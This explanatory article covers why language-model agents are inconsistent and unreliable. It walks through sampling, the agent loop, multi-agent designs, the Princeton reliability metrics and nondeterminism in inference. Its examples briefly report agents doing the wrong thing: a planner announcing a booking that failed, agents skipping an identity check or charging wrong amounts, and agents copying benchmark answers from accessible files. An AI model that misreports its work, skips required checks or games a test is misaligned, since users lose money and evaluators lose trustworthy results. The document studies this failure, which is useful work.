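# Why generative models are brittle and unpredictable, and what must improve before several can act together for a user

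## How a generative model carries out a task, alone or with others

A generative model is a computer program trained on a very large number of examples to produce new text, images or sound. The most widely used are large language models, which produce text and are the basis of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People at first mostly asked these models questions, but now they also give them tasks, such as repairing a program, dealing with a customer or buying a ticket. To carry out a task, a model needs ordinary software that can run a search, open a file or send a payment. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with such software. The model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. Two or more agents that exchange messages, or act on the same things, make up a multi-agent system.

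When an agent makes a mistaken payment, the money has already left the account, whereas a reader can ignore a bad paragraph. Someone who hands a task to an agent therefore cares not only about how often it succeeds but also about its reliability, which is roughly how consistently and predictably it performs and how bad its failures are. Much of what makes agents unreliable comes from how models generate text.

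### One token at a time

Technically, a language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model's vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". Its hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software then draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the draw was "all", the next distribution gives "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This process repeats until the model produces a special marker that ends the response.

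A model's context is the text it works from at any moment. The software adds each token to the context as soon as it draws it, so a poor draw influences what follows just as much as a good one. Because the draw is random, two runs with the four probabilities above would begin with different words about two-thirds of the time.

Operators can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, written τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At τ = 2, the distribution is flatter, with "all" at 0.35 and "that" at 0.15. An operator can also remove the random draw by setting the software to always take the most probable token, but that token may still be wrong, and Barolo warns that the text becomes dull and repetitive.

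A neural network computes the probabilities through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so what a user explains in a conversation affects its output only while the explanation remains in the context. Any memory between conversations has to come from other software.

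### How training shapes the probabilities

A model first learns its weights in pre-training. It predicts the next token of a real text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Jurafsky and Martin liken the process to a game that Claude Shannon described around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text one piece at a time and is told the right answer after each wrong guess. A network that learns to predict text well also learns grammar, many facts and some arithmetic.

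Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not necessarily follow instructions. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since instructions on a worksheet often come one after another.

Developers address this with further training. In instruction tuning, the model continues to train on next-token prediction, now using examples that pair an instruction with a good response. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model generates whole responses, each response gets a score, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The scores can come from a second network, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which ones they prefer. For mathematics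 or code, a program can score the response by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they use it to train models to write out their working, the "chain of thought", before they answer.

All of this training changes the probabilities of the model's outputs, but it doesn't install a rule that the model cannot break. The instruction "never go over the budget" makes an over-budget purchase less probable, and how much less depends on the training and the rest of the context.

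The scores also only approximate what people want. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a training example in which the preferred reply to a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie is false, but was chosen because it was better than the alternative. Automatic checks avoid that problem, but they cover only what a program can test, and a reply can have the right format or keywords and still be wrong. For a holiday booking, software can easily verify that the total is below a limit, but it is much harder to score whether the travellers would like the hotel.

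### The agent loop

A model on its own cannot look anything up. In Barolo's example, a model asked about today's weather in Vienna can only produce a guess or a statement that it has no access to the data. Developers therefore train models to write a request in a fixed format, which in this case contains the name of a function, get_weather, and a parameter, Vienna. The model only writes the request. Software around it recognises the request, calls a weather service and adds the reply to the context, which the model then uses to generate an answer. Jurafsky and Martin stress that this is still token prediction, with a set of actions added to the tokens that the model can produce.

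The software around the model is the scaffold (some engineers say "harness"). It supplies the tools, the memory and the standing instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the same line between GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system with web access, content processing and a chat window built around several models. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

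1. The scaffold puts together a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
2. The model generates tokens from that prompt. They amount either to a tool call or to a message for the user.
3. After a tool call, the scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and goes back to step 2.
4. After a message, the loop stops and control returns to the user.

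Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which starts as the task description. The model maps the history to an action, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment, meaning everything the tools read or change, returns a result, oₜ = E(aₜ). The scaffold then appends the action and result to the history, so that hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ). The next action depends only on this history. If an airline's page shows yesterday's fare, that fare enters the history and later actions rely on it.

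Jurafsky and Martin reprint a run of ReAct, an early design of this kind, in which the model recovers from a failed search. The question was which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was designed for. The model searched for the remote and found the program's name, Front Row. A search for "Front Row" found no such page but returned some similar titles, so the model searched for "Front Row (software)" and found the answer, the keyboard's function keys. The failed search did no harm because the tool reported the failure clearly and the model could easily search again. A failed payment may not be reported as clearly, and a second attempt may be costly.

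The loop ends at step 4, when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. In Bolin's example, the message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The basic loop has no step that checks such a message against the files on the disk, though developers can, and often should, add one.

The history also keeps growing, but every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When a Codex conversation gets too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. If the user mentioned early on that one traveller cannot manage stairs and the shorter version omits this, the model carries out the later steps without that information.

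Every tool call passes through the scaffold, so a developer can put hard limits there. A few lines of ordinary code can block any payment above €1,200, whatever tokens the model produces. But each limit restricts only the tools it is applied to. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can do on the user's machine, applies to Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own limits.

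### Four ways of joining agents

An agent can plan, search, book and check its own work in one loop. Kim and colleagues still count this as a single agent because it all happens in one history. Separate agents have separate histories, even if the same model powers them all, and information passes between those histories only through a message or a shared file. A message is nearly always shorter than the history behind it, so it leaves out some information.

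Kim and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by which agents may send messages to which others. In an independent system, the agents do not communicate, and a final step collects their output. For example, three agents might each look for a hotel, and the user would receive the three lists joined together. In Kim and colleagues' version, this step does not compare the lists, so a wrong price in one of them reaches the user.

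A centralized system has an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the task, hands out the parts and collects the results. The other agents exchange messages only with it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives the example of a research project in which an orchestrator assigns the literature search, the summaries, the trial code and the validation to different agents. Depending on the design, the orchestrator can also overrule the other agents and decide when the work is finished. Those agents generally don't see the whole task, so they are poorly placed to notice if the orchestrator divides it badly.

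In a decentralized system, every agent can message every other, no agent is in charge, and the agents exchange views over several rounds until they settle on an answer. As an example, Reid and colleagues suggest a group of specialist agents working out together why a piece of infrastructure failed. A system of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is six for four agents and 45 for ten.

A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator but also lets some of the other agents message each other directly. An agent that finds a flight landing at 23:40 could tell the agent choosing a hotel to look for one where reception is open late.

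Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is deciding who does what. Agents can exchange many messages and still coordinate badly, for example when two of them each book the user a room for the same night. No single way of organizing agents suits every task.

### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose a user types, "Three nights in Lisbon for two people, Friday to Monday, no more than €1,200 for flights and hotel." Four agents handle the request. The planner acts as orchestrator and divides up the work. The searcher looks up flights and rooms. The checker compares the proposed bookings with the user's request. The booker, which has access to the user's card, then makes the reservations and pays. This centralized system is small and its task is ordinary, but it can still fail in many places.

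| Stage | How a mistake can enter | What can still catch it | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner takes the request | The user never mentioned luggage, and the planner assumes there is none | A question back to the user | Yes |
| The planner briefs the searcher | The brief omits "for two people" | The checker, if it has the user's own words | Yes |
| The searcher reports prices | It misreads a fare or finds an old page | A second look at the airline's site | Yes |
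| The checker approves | It sees only the searcher's summary | The price on the payment page | Yes |
| The booker pays | The connection drops after payment, and a second attempt pays again | A spending limit in the scaffold, or an alert from the bank | The hotel perhaps, a non-refundable flight no |
| The planner reports back | It announces a booking that failed | The user, when no confirmation arrives | Only by booking again, perhaps at a higher price |

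An agent can do its own part correctly and still make matters worse if an earlier agent has passed it a mistake. For example, the searcher finds flights at €210 per person but reports €210 as the price for both travellers. The planner adds €870 for three nights at the hotel, gets €1,080 and passes the plan on. The true total is €1,290, which is €90 over budget. Reid and colleagues describe a similar error in an imaginary factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and the purchasing agent accepts the forecast and places rush orders for 105,000 units.

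If the checker relies on the searcher's summary, it adds €210 and €870, finds that the total is under €1,200, and approves. If it opens the airline's page, it has a fair chance of finding the error. The next chance to catch it is on the payment page, where the airline asks for €420. The booker has a reason to stop there if its instructions were "Book this flight if the price for both is €210", but not if they were only "Book this flight".

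The order of the bookings matters too. If the booker reserves a room with free cancellation before booking flights, the user can still back out when the €420 appears. If it pays for non-refundable flights first, only a cheaper hotel can keep the trip within budget.

Some remedies apply to a single agent, such as reading a fare correctly or stopping when a price looks wrong. Others apply to how the agents are arranged, such as which agents have the user's original words, which agent checks the work and against what, and which step comes last. Good agents are not enough, since, as Reid and colleagues put it, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". This leaves the question of what each agent needs, and what the group needs, before the user can make a request and leave them to carry it out.

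## Reliability is not the same as average success

Developers usually test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and report the share of tasks it completes. This success rate is an average, and two agents with the same average can behave very differently.

### Two agents that both average 75%

Suppose agent A always completes the same 75% of a benchmark's tasks and never completes the rest, while agent B has a 75% chance of completing any task on each attempt. One run through the benchmark gives both about the same score. But if a tester runs every task eight times, agent A completes 75% of the tasks all eight times, and agent B only about 10%.

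Researchers describe this difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task and its attempts are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ. A benchmark averages each measure over its tasks. Agent A always succeeds on 75% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 75%. Agent B has a 75% chance of success on every task, so its pass@8 is 99.998% and its pass^8 is 0.75⁸, or 10%. Every other agent that averages 75% falls between them, because for a given average, pass^k is lowest when all tasks have the same chance of success and highest when the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task.

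Agent B is better for writing a program that comes with good tests, since the user can rerun the agent until the tests pass. Agent A is better for buying flights, because its user can learn which bookings it cannot handle and make those by hand, whereas any of agent B's purchases could be wrong.

Real agents fall between these two extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, reports how long a task an agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR predicts that OpenAI's GPT-5 will succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so GPT-5's pass^6 on these tasks is about 33% and its pass@6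 is about 67%. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run of every task, the figures would be about 2% and 98%.

τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a benchmark the company Sierra released in June 2024, runs agents repeatedly on the same requests from simulated customers. Agents based on GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and only about 25% when they had to succeed at the same task all eight times. Requiring repeated success can also change which model ranks higher. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which ranks models as in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 has a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4.6 (68% against 67%), but Claude Opus 4.6 has a higher pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three runs (58% against 53%).

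### Four dimensions of reliability

A high pass^k still leaves out much of what a user would mean by "reliable", because it is measured by repeating the same task under the same conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems whose failures can kill people. They found the same four concerns across these fields and used them as the dimensions of an agent's reliability.

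Consistency means getting the same outcome when the same task is run again. If a user asks for the trip to Lisbon twice, with the same fares on offer, a consistent agent stays within the €1,200 both times or goes over it both times. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change but the task does not. For example, the user might write "two of us" instead of "two people", or the airline's site might time out or show dates in another format.

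Predictability is whether the user can tell from the agent's stated confidence when it is likely to fail. An agent that reports "I'm not sure this fare covers both travellers" gives the user a reason to check before paying. Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often the agent breaks the limits set for it and how much damage results. They describe two agents that manage files, one that puts a file in the wrong folder when it fails and another that has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Both have a success rate of 80%, which counts the two kinds of failure equally.

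Engineers have long defined reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that this definition does not yet fit agents. An agent may encounter web pages and requests that nobody listed in advance, so there is no agreed set of conditions over which to calculate a probability. It is also unclear whether an agent has failed if it gets the right result by breaking a rule. The researchers therefore describe their measures as a working substitute until the field develops something more formal.

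### How the Princeton study measured them

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. An answer counts only if it matches the known one. They also used airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where an agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so the study kept only the 26 they had verified.

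The study's protocol calls for five runs of each task. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that allow it, so any remaining variation does not come from random token sampling. They also changed the conditions in three ways. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The test software gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, for example with a simulated timeout or server error. It also changed the format of the tools, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

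From these runs they calculated twelve measures. The main measure of consistency is outcome consistency. If a share p̂ of an agent's runs on a task succeed, the task scores (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Agent A from the earlier example would score 1. Agent B, with its 75% chance of success, would score 0.25 over many runs, but would average about 0.40 with only five runs per task, because some tasks would end the same way all five times by luck.

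One further measure of consistency compares how often an agent uses each type of action on different runs, and another compares the order of its actions. A third, resource consistency, is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of the cost, time or number of calls, divided by its mean.

The robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75. Paraphrases, faults and tool formats each get a separate score.

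Predictability also has several measures. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Its score is 1 minus the weighted average gap between average confidence and success rate across groups of tasks sorted by confidence. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures. Its score is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score combines the two as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

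The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs that break a rule and the average severity of those breaches. A low-severity breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs with an average severity of 0.6, so its score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96, according to the study's results page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

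The overall reliability score is the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, where the predictability score is the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average can hide a rare disaster.

### What the final version found

An early preprint of the study covered 14 models and miscalculated outcome consistency, giving every task with mixed results a score of 0. The final version and the group's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, correct this error. The newest models on the dashboard date from April and May 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

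The study's main finding is that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy (the average success rate). Between Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, average accuracy on the two benchmarks rose from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.85. The table's figures for four models come from the dashboard's *Provider* page for Google, its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and its τ-bench pages for GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku.

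| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to paraphrase | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
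| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Outcome consistency has barely risen with accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku is as consistent as Gemini 3.5 Flash on GAIA because it fails the same questions every time. The consistency formula gives higher scores to agents whose accuracy is far above or below 50%. Over five runs, an agent with a 12.9% chance of success on every task would average a consistency score of 0.64, while one with a 62.8% chance would average 0.25. GPT-5.5's 0.60 on GAIA is therefore less poor than it looks next to Claude 3 Haiku's 0.84, but many of its answers still changed from run to run.

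Small differences in the table may mean little. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795, against 79.5% and 0.829 for GPT-5.5. These percentages fit three runs of each task, not the five in the protocol. On that reading, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 47 of 78 runs and GPT-5.5 in 62. GPT-5.5 therefore had 15 more successful runs, but its higher consistency reflects only one fewer task with mixed results, five of the 26 against six for GPT-5.2.

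Agents also vary in how they work: they tend to use the same types of action on each run but in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.82 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order. Costs vary too, so someone who pays for each run could not budget closely. GPT-5.5's resource consistency of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean cost.

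Most models score close to 1 on robustness to faults and to changed tool formats. The result for faults is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to the pseudocode in the paper, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so an agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls. Paraphrases lowered accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell by almost a third. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that paraphrases do less damage on τ-bench because few sequences of actions are valid there, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of a question can start a quite different search.

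Calibration and discrimination, the two sides of predictability, have not always improved together. Calibration has generally improved and was strongest in recent Claude models. But on GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence is closer to its real success rate but is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. A user with time to check only ten answers out of a hundred would do little better by choosing the ten that model rated least certain than by picking ten at random.

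Safety has improved a great deal since the oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, which broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs. GPT-5.2 did so in 5.1% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 6.4%. The most common breach in every model was a wrong amount of money, such as an incorrect charge or refund. These errors are among the most serious that an agent spending its user's money could make.

### How much weight the figures can bear

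Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do. They also tested agents with only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different scaffold could change the results. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which can be wrong. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

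The overall score depends on choices that other researchers could reasonably make differently, such as giving three dimensions equal weight. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the early version, reports that they chose their measures before running the experiments so that the results could not influence the choice. The measures were also meant to be independent of accuracy, but choosing them in advance does not ensure that. An agent that always states its true average success rate gets a Brier score of 0.75 if that rate is 50%, and 0.84 if it is 80%, without being any better at telling its successes from its failures. Some of the rise in overall reliability therefore reflects only the rise in accuracy, which if anything strengthens the finding that reliability has lagged. It is hard to say how large the lag is, because a percentage point of accuracy is not equivalent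 to a hundredth of a reliability score.

Faults in the test software could also have inflated the consistency scores. Before the final version, agents working on the GAIA benchmark could sometimes find the correct answers in a file they had access to or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing software component also made them fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. An agent that always copied the answer, or could never open the file, would have counted as perfectly consistent. The researchers have since fixed these faults.

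Finally, the study is too small to detect rare failures. Even if an agent completed all 26 τ-bench tasks five times each, its true failure rate could be about 2%. For a similar reason, METR does not publish the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The right result by a different route

Suppose an agent books the right trip to Lisbon every time, but does it differently on each run. It might reserve the hotel first, pay for the flights first, or use a travel site for both. It is unclear whether such an agent is fully reliable.

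Under Rabanser and colleagues' formulas, an agent that reaches the same result by different routes is not fully reliable, because the similarity of its actions makes up a third of its consistency score and so a ninth of its overall score. If the agent scored 0.6 for similarity and 1 for everything else, its overall reliability would be 0.96. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a rival benchmark, combines repeated runs, changes to the task and tool faults in one measure. It counts a run as correct if the agent reaches an equivalent end state, so taking a different route would not lower the agent's score.

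There is a good case for judging an agent only by the end state. A user who asks for a trip hasn't asked for a particular order of bookings, and an agent that knows several ways to do the task may cope better when one of them is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, and suggest leaving the similarity of actions out of the score where flexibility is useful.

But the end state does not show what the agent risked on the way. Paying for non-refundable flights before the hotel is riskier than the reverse, but if rooms are available, both orders end in the same correct booking. In another example, from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The caller is the customer, so no harm follows, but an impostor with a guessed booking reference could have got through the same way.

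Making an agent take the same route every time would not make it reliable, because it could skip the identity check every time. Every route it may take has to be acceptable, and a tester can check this by comparing the agent's actions with explicit rules, such as "verify the caller first" or "don't buy anything non-refundable until the whole trip is available". An agent that follows such rules can be reliable even if it takes a different route each time. But it needs more test runs than an agent with one fixed route, because a dangerous route that it takes once in fifty runs will probably not appear in five.

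## Inconsistency: why the same request gives different results

The agents in the Princeton study often got different results on repeated runs, even though Rabanser and colleagues had turned off random sampling wherever the developer allowed it. Random sampling is therefore only one cause of inconsistency. Another is rounding, because the hardware and software that run a model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In a long task, one different choice early on can also change what an agent searches for, what it finds and how the task ends.

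### Random sampling

Temperature controls how often random sampling picks a token other than the most probable one. Suppose that for the first word of an agent's first search for the Lisbon trip, the model gives "flights" a probability of 0.6, "hotels" 0.3 and "trains" 0.1. The chance that two runs begin with the same word is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, or 0.46.

| Temperature | "flights" | "hotels" | "trains" | Chance that two runs match |
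|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | under 0.01 | 89% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the most probable token.

A user can also repeat a run without lowering the temperature, by reusing its seed. The seed is the starting number that a formula, called a pseudo-random number generator, turns into the random-looking sequence used to draw tokens. The same seed gives the same tokens every time if the model, the context and the arithmetic are also the same (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*), but in practice the arithmetic often differs.

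### Rounding and other people's requests

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact total is 1,242. If it works from left to right, 1,230 + 4 makes 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. The same happens with the other two fours, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,230 from the first pair and 8 from the second, which add up to 1,238, and it rounds that to 1,240.

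Real computers keep more digits, but a model's output depends on billions of such operations. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He added eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

The order varies because servers process many users' requests in batches and adapt the work to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip with two processors, which must add up a row of four numbers for each request. For one request, the chip splits the row, and each processor adds one pair. For four requests, each processor takes whole rows and adds each one from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would give 1,240 on a quiet server and 1,230 on a busy one.

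The server is deterministic if it receives exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't control what other people send. Many engineers had instead attributed the differing results to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. He showed that this is not what happens when a language model generates text. He ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) and got exactly the same result each time.

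These differences are usually far too small to change which token is most probable, but they can change it when two tokens are almost tied. He asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference did no harm.

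Each token depends on the ones before it, so once two answers to the same request differ by a token, they rarely match again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests through a small Llama model one at a time and again on a busy server. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. But after the first different token, most had almost no further stretch in common. Even a small chance of a token changing adds up over a long answer. If it were one in a thousand for each token, 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change.

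Besides batch size, the number and version of GPUs change the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The paper found the effect especially large in models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

### Making a server repeatable

He's solution was to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they always add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generating answers took longer. A smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after He improved one kernel.

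SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now offer deterministic modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described SGLang's mode in the same month as He's essay. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels in training its DeepSeek-V4 models.

Estimates of how much deterministic inference slows a server vary widely with the model, the hardware and the workload. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, SGLang switched the whole batch to slower kernels and output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's deterministic mode cut output by up to 74%.

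Both groups looked for faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens in the ordinary fast way, then recompute them in blocks of a fixed size. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of requests need no correction, and requests that do not need determinism skip the check. Zhao and colleagues process each new prompt on its own, then generate tokens in batches that always have 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy requests. Their method produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works well on a busy server but poorly on a quiet one, where nearly all the places hold dummies.

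None of this guarantees the same answer everywhere. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, software version, number format or the number of GPUs sharing the model. Even on one machine, deterministic modes do not always give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang by comparing the raw scores from which a server computes probabilities. The tests changed the batch, split a prompt into pieces and reused earlier computations, all of which can affect how kernels calculate the scores. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with a small Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every type of test with a small Gemma model. A mismatch in the last digit of a score usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, so the results do not show how often users would see a different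 answer.

Qin and colleagues then built a server, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that such changes cannot affect the scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or either program's ordinary mode. Users can therefore get exact repetition on a fixed machine with a supported model, but most commercial services do not promise it.

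### How one token changes a whole task

A different token may change only the phrasing in a conversation, but in an agent it may be part of a tool call. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer who disputes a refund. On one run the support agent asks the customer a question, on another it looks up the account, and on a third it passes the case to a person. Each action brings back different information, so the runs tend to differ more with each step.

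*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how often caching causes this. An agent sends its whole history to the model at every step, so servers save time by storing and reusing their computations for the part they have already processed. This reuse can change the order of additions, just as a different batch can. The researchers ran 80 multi-step tasks with the temperature at zero and only one request on the server at a time. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. Turning reuse on changed the course of 37% of the tasks for a small Qwen model. The figure rose to 83% when they stored the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, as people often do to fit a model on their own computer.

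In a separate test on school mathematics problems, caching turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in average accuracy.

The point at which two runs diverge also matters. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that counts late differences between two action sequences more heavily than early ones. They reason that an agent often has to explore at the start, whereas differences near the end suggest that it still has not settled on what to do. For the trip to Lisbon, which flight the booker pays for matters far more than which airline's site the searcher opens first. But this weighting would give too little weight to an early mistake that cannot be undone.

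An agent's surroundings also change between runs. If a fare has risen since yesterday, even a deterministic agent may book a different flight, and that may be the right choice.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

A user who gets a bad result may want to know whether trying again would help. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examines the related question of how much of a model's error is systematic and how much varies from run to run. The researchers wanted to know whether very capable AI would do harm by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The second possibility comes from an essay by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who called humans "a hot mess".

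Their method splits error into bias² + variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. The share of error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence".

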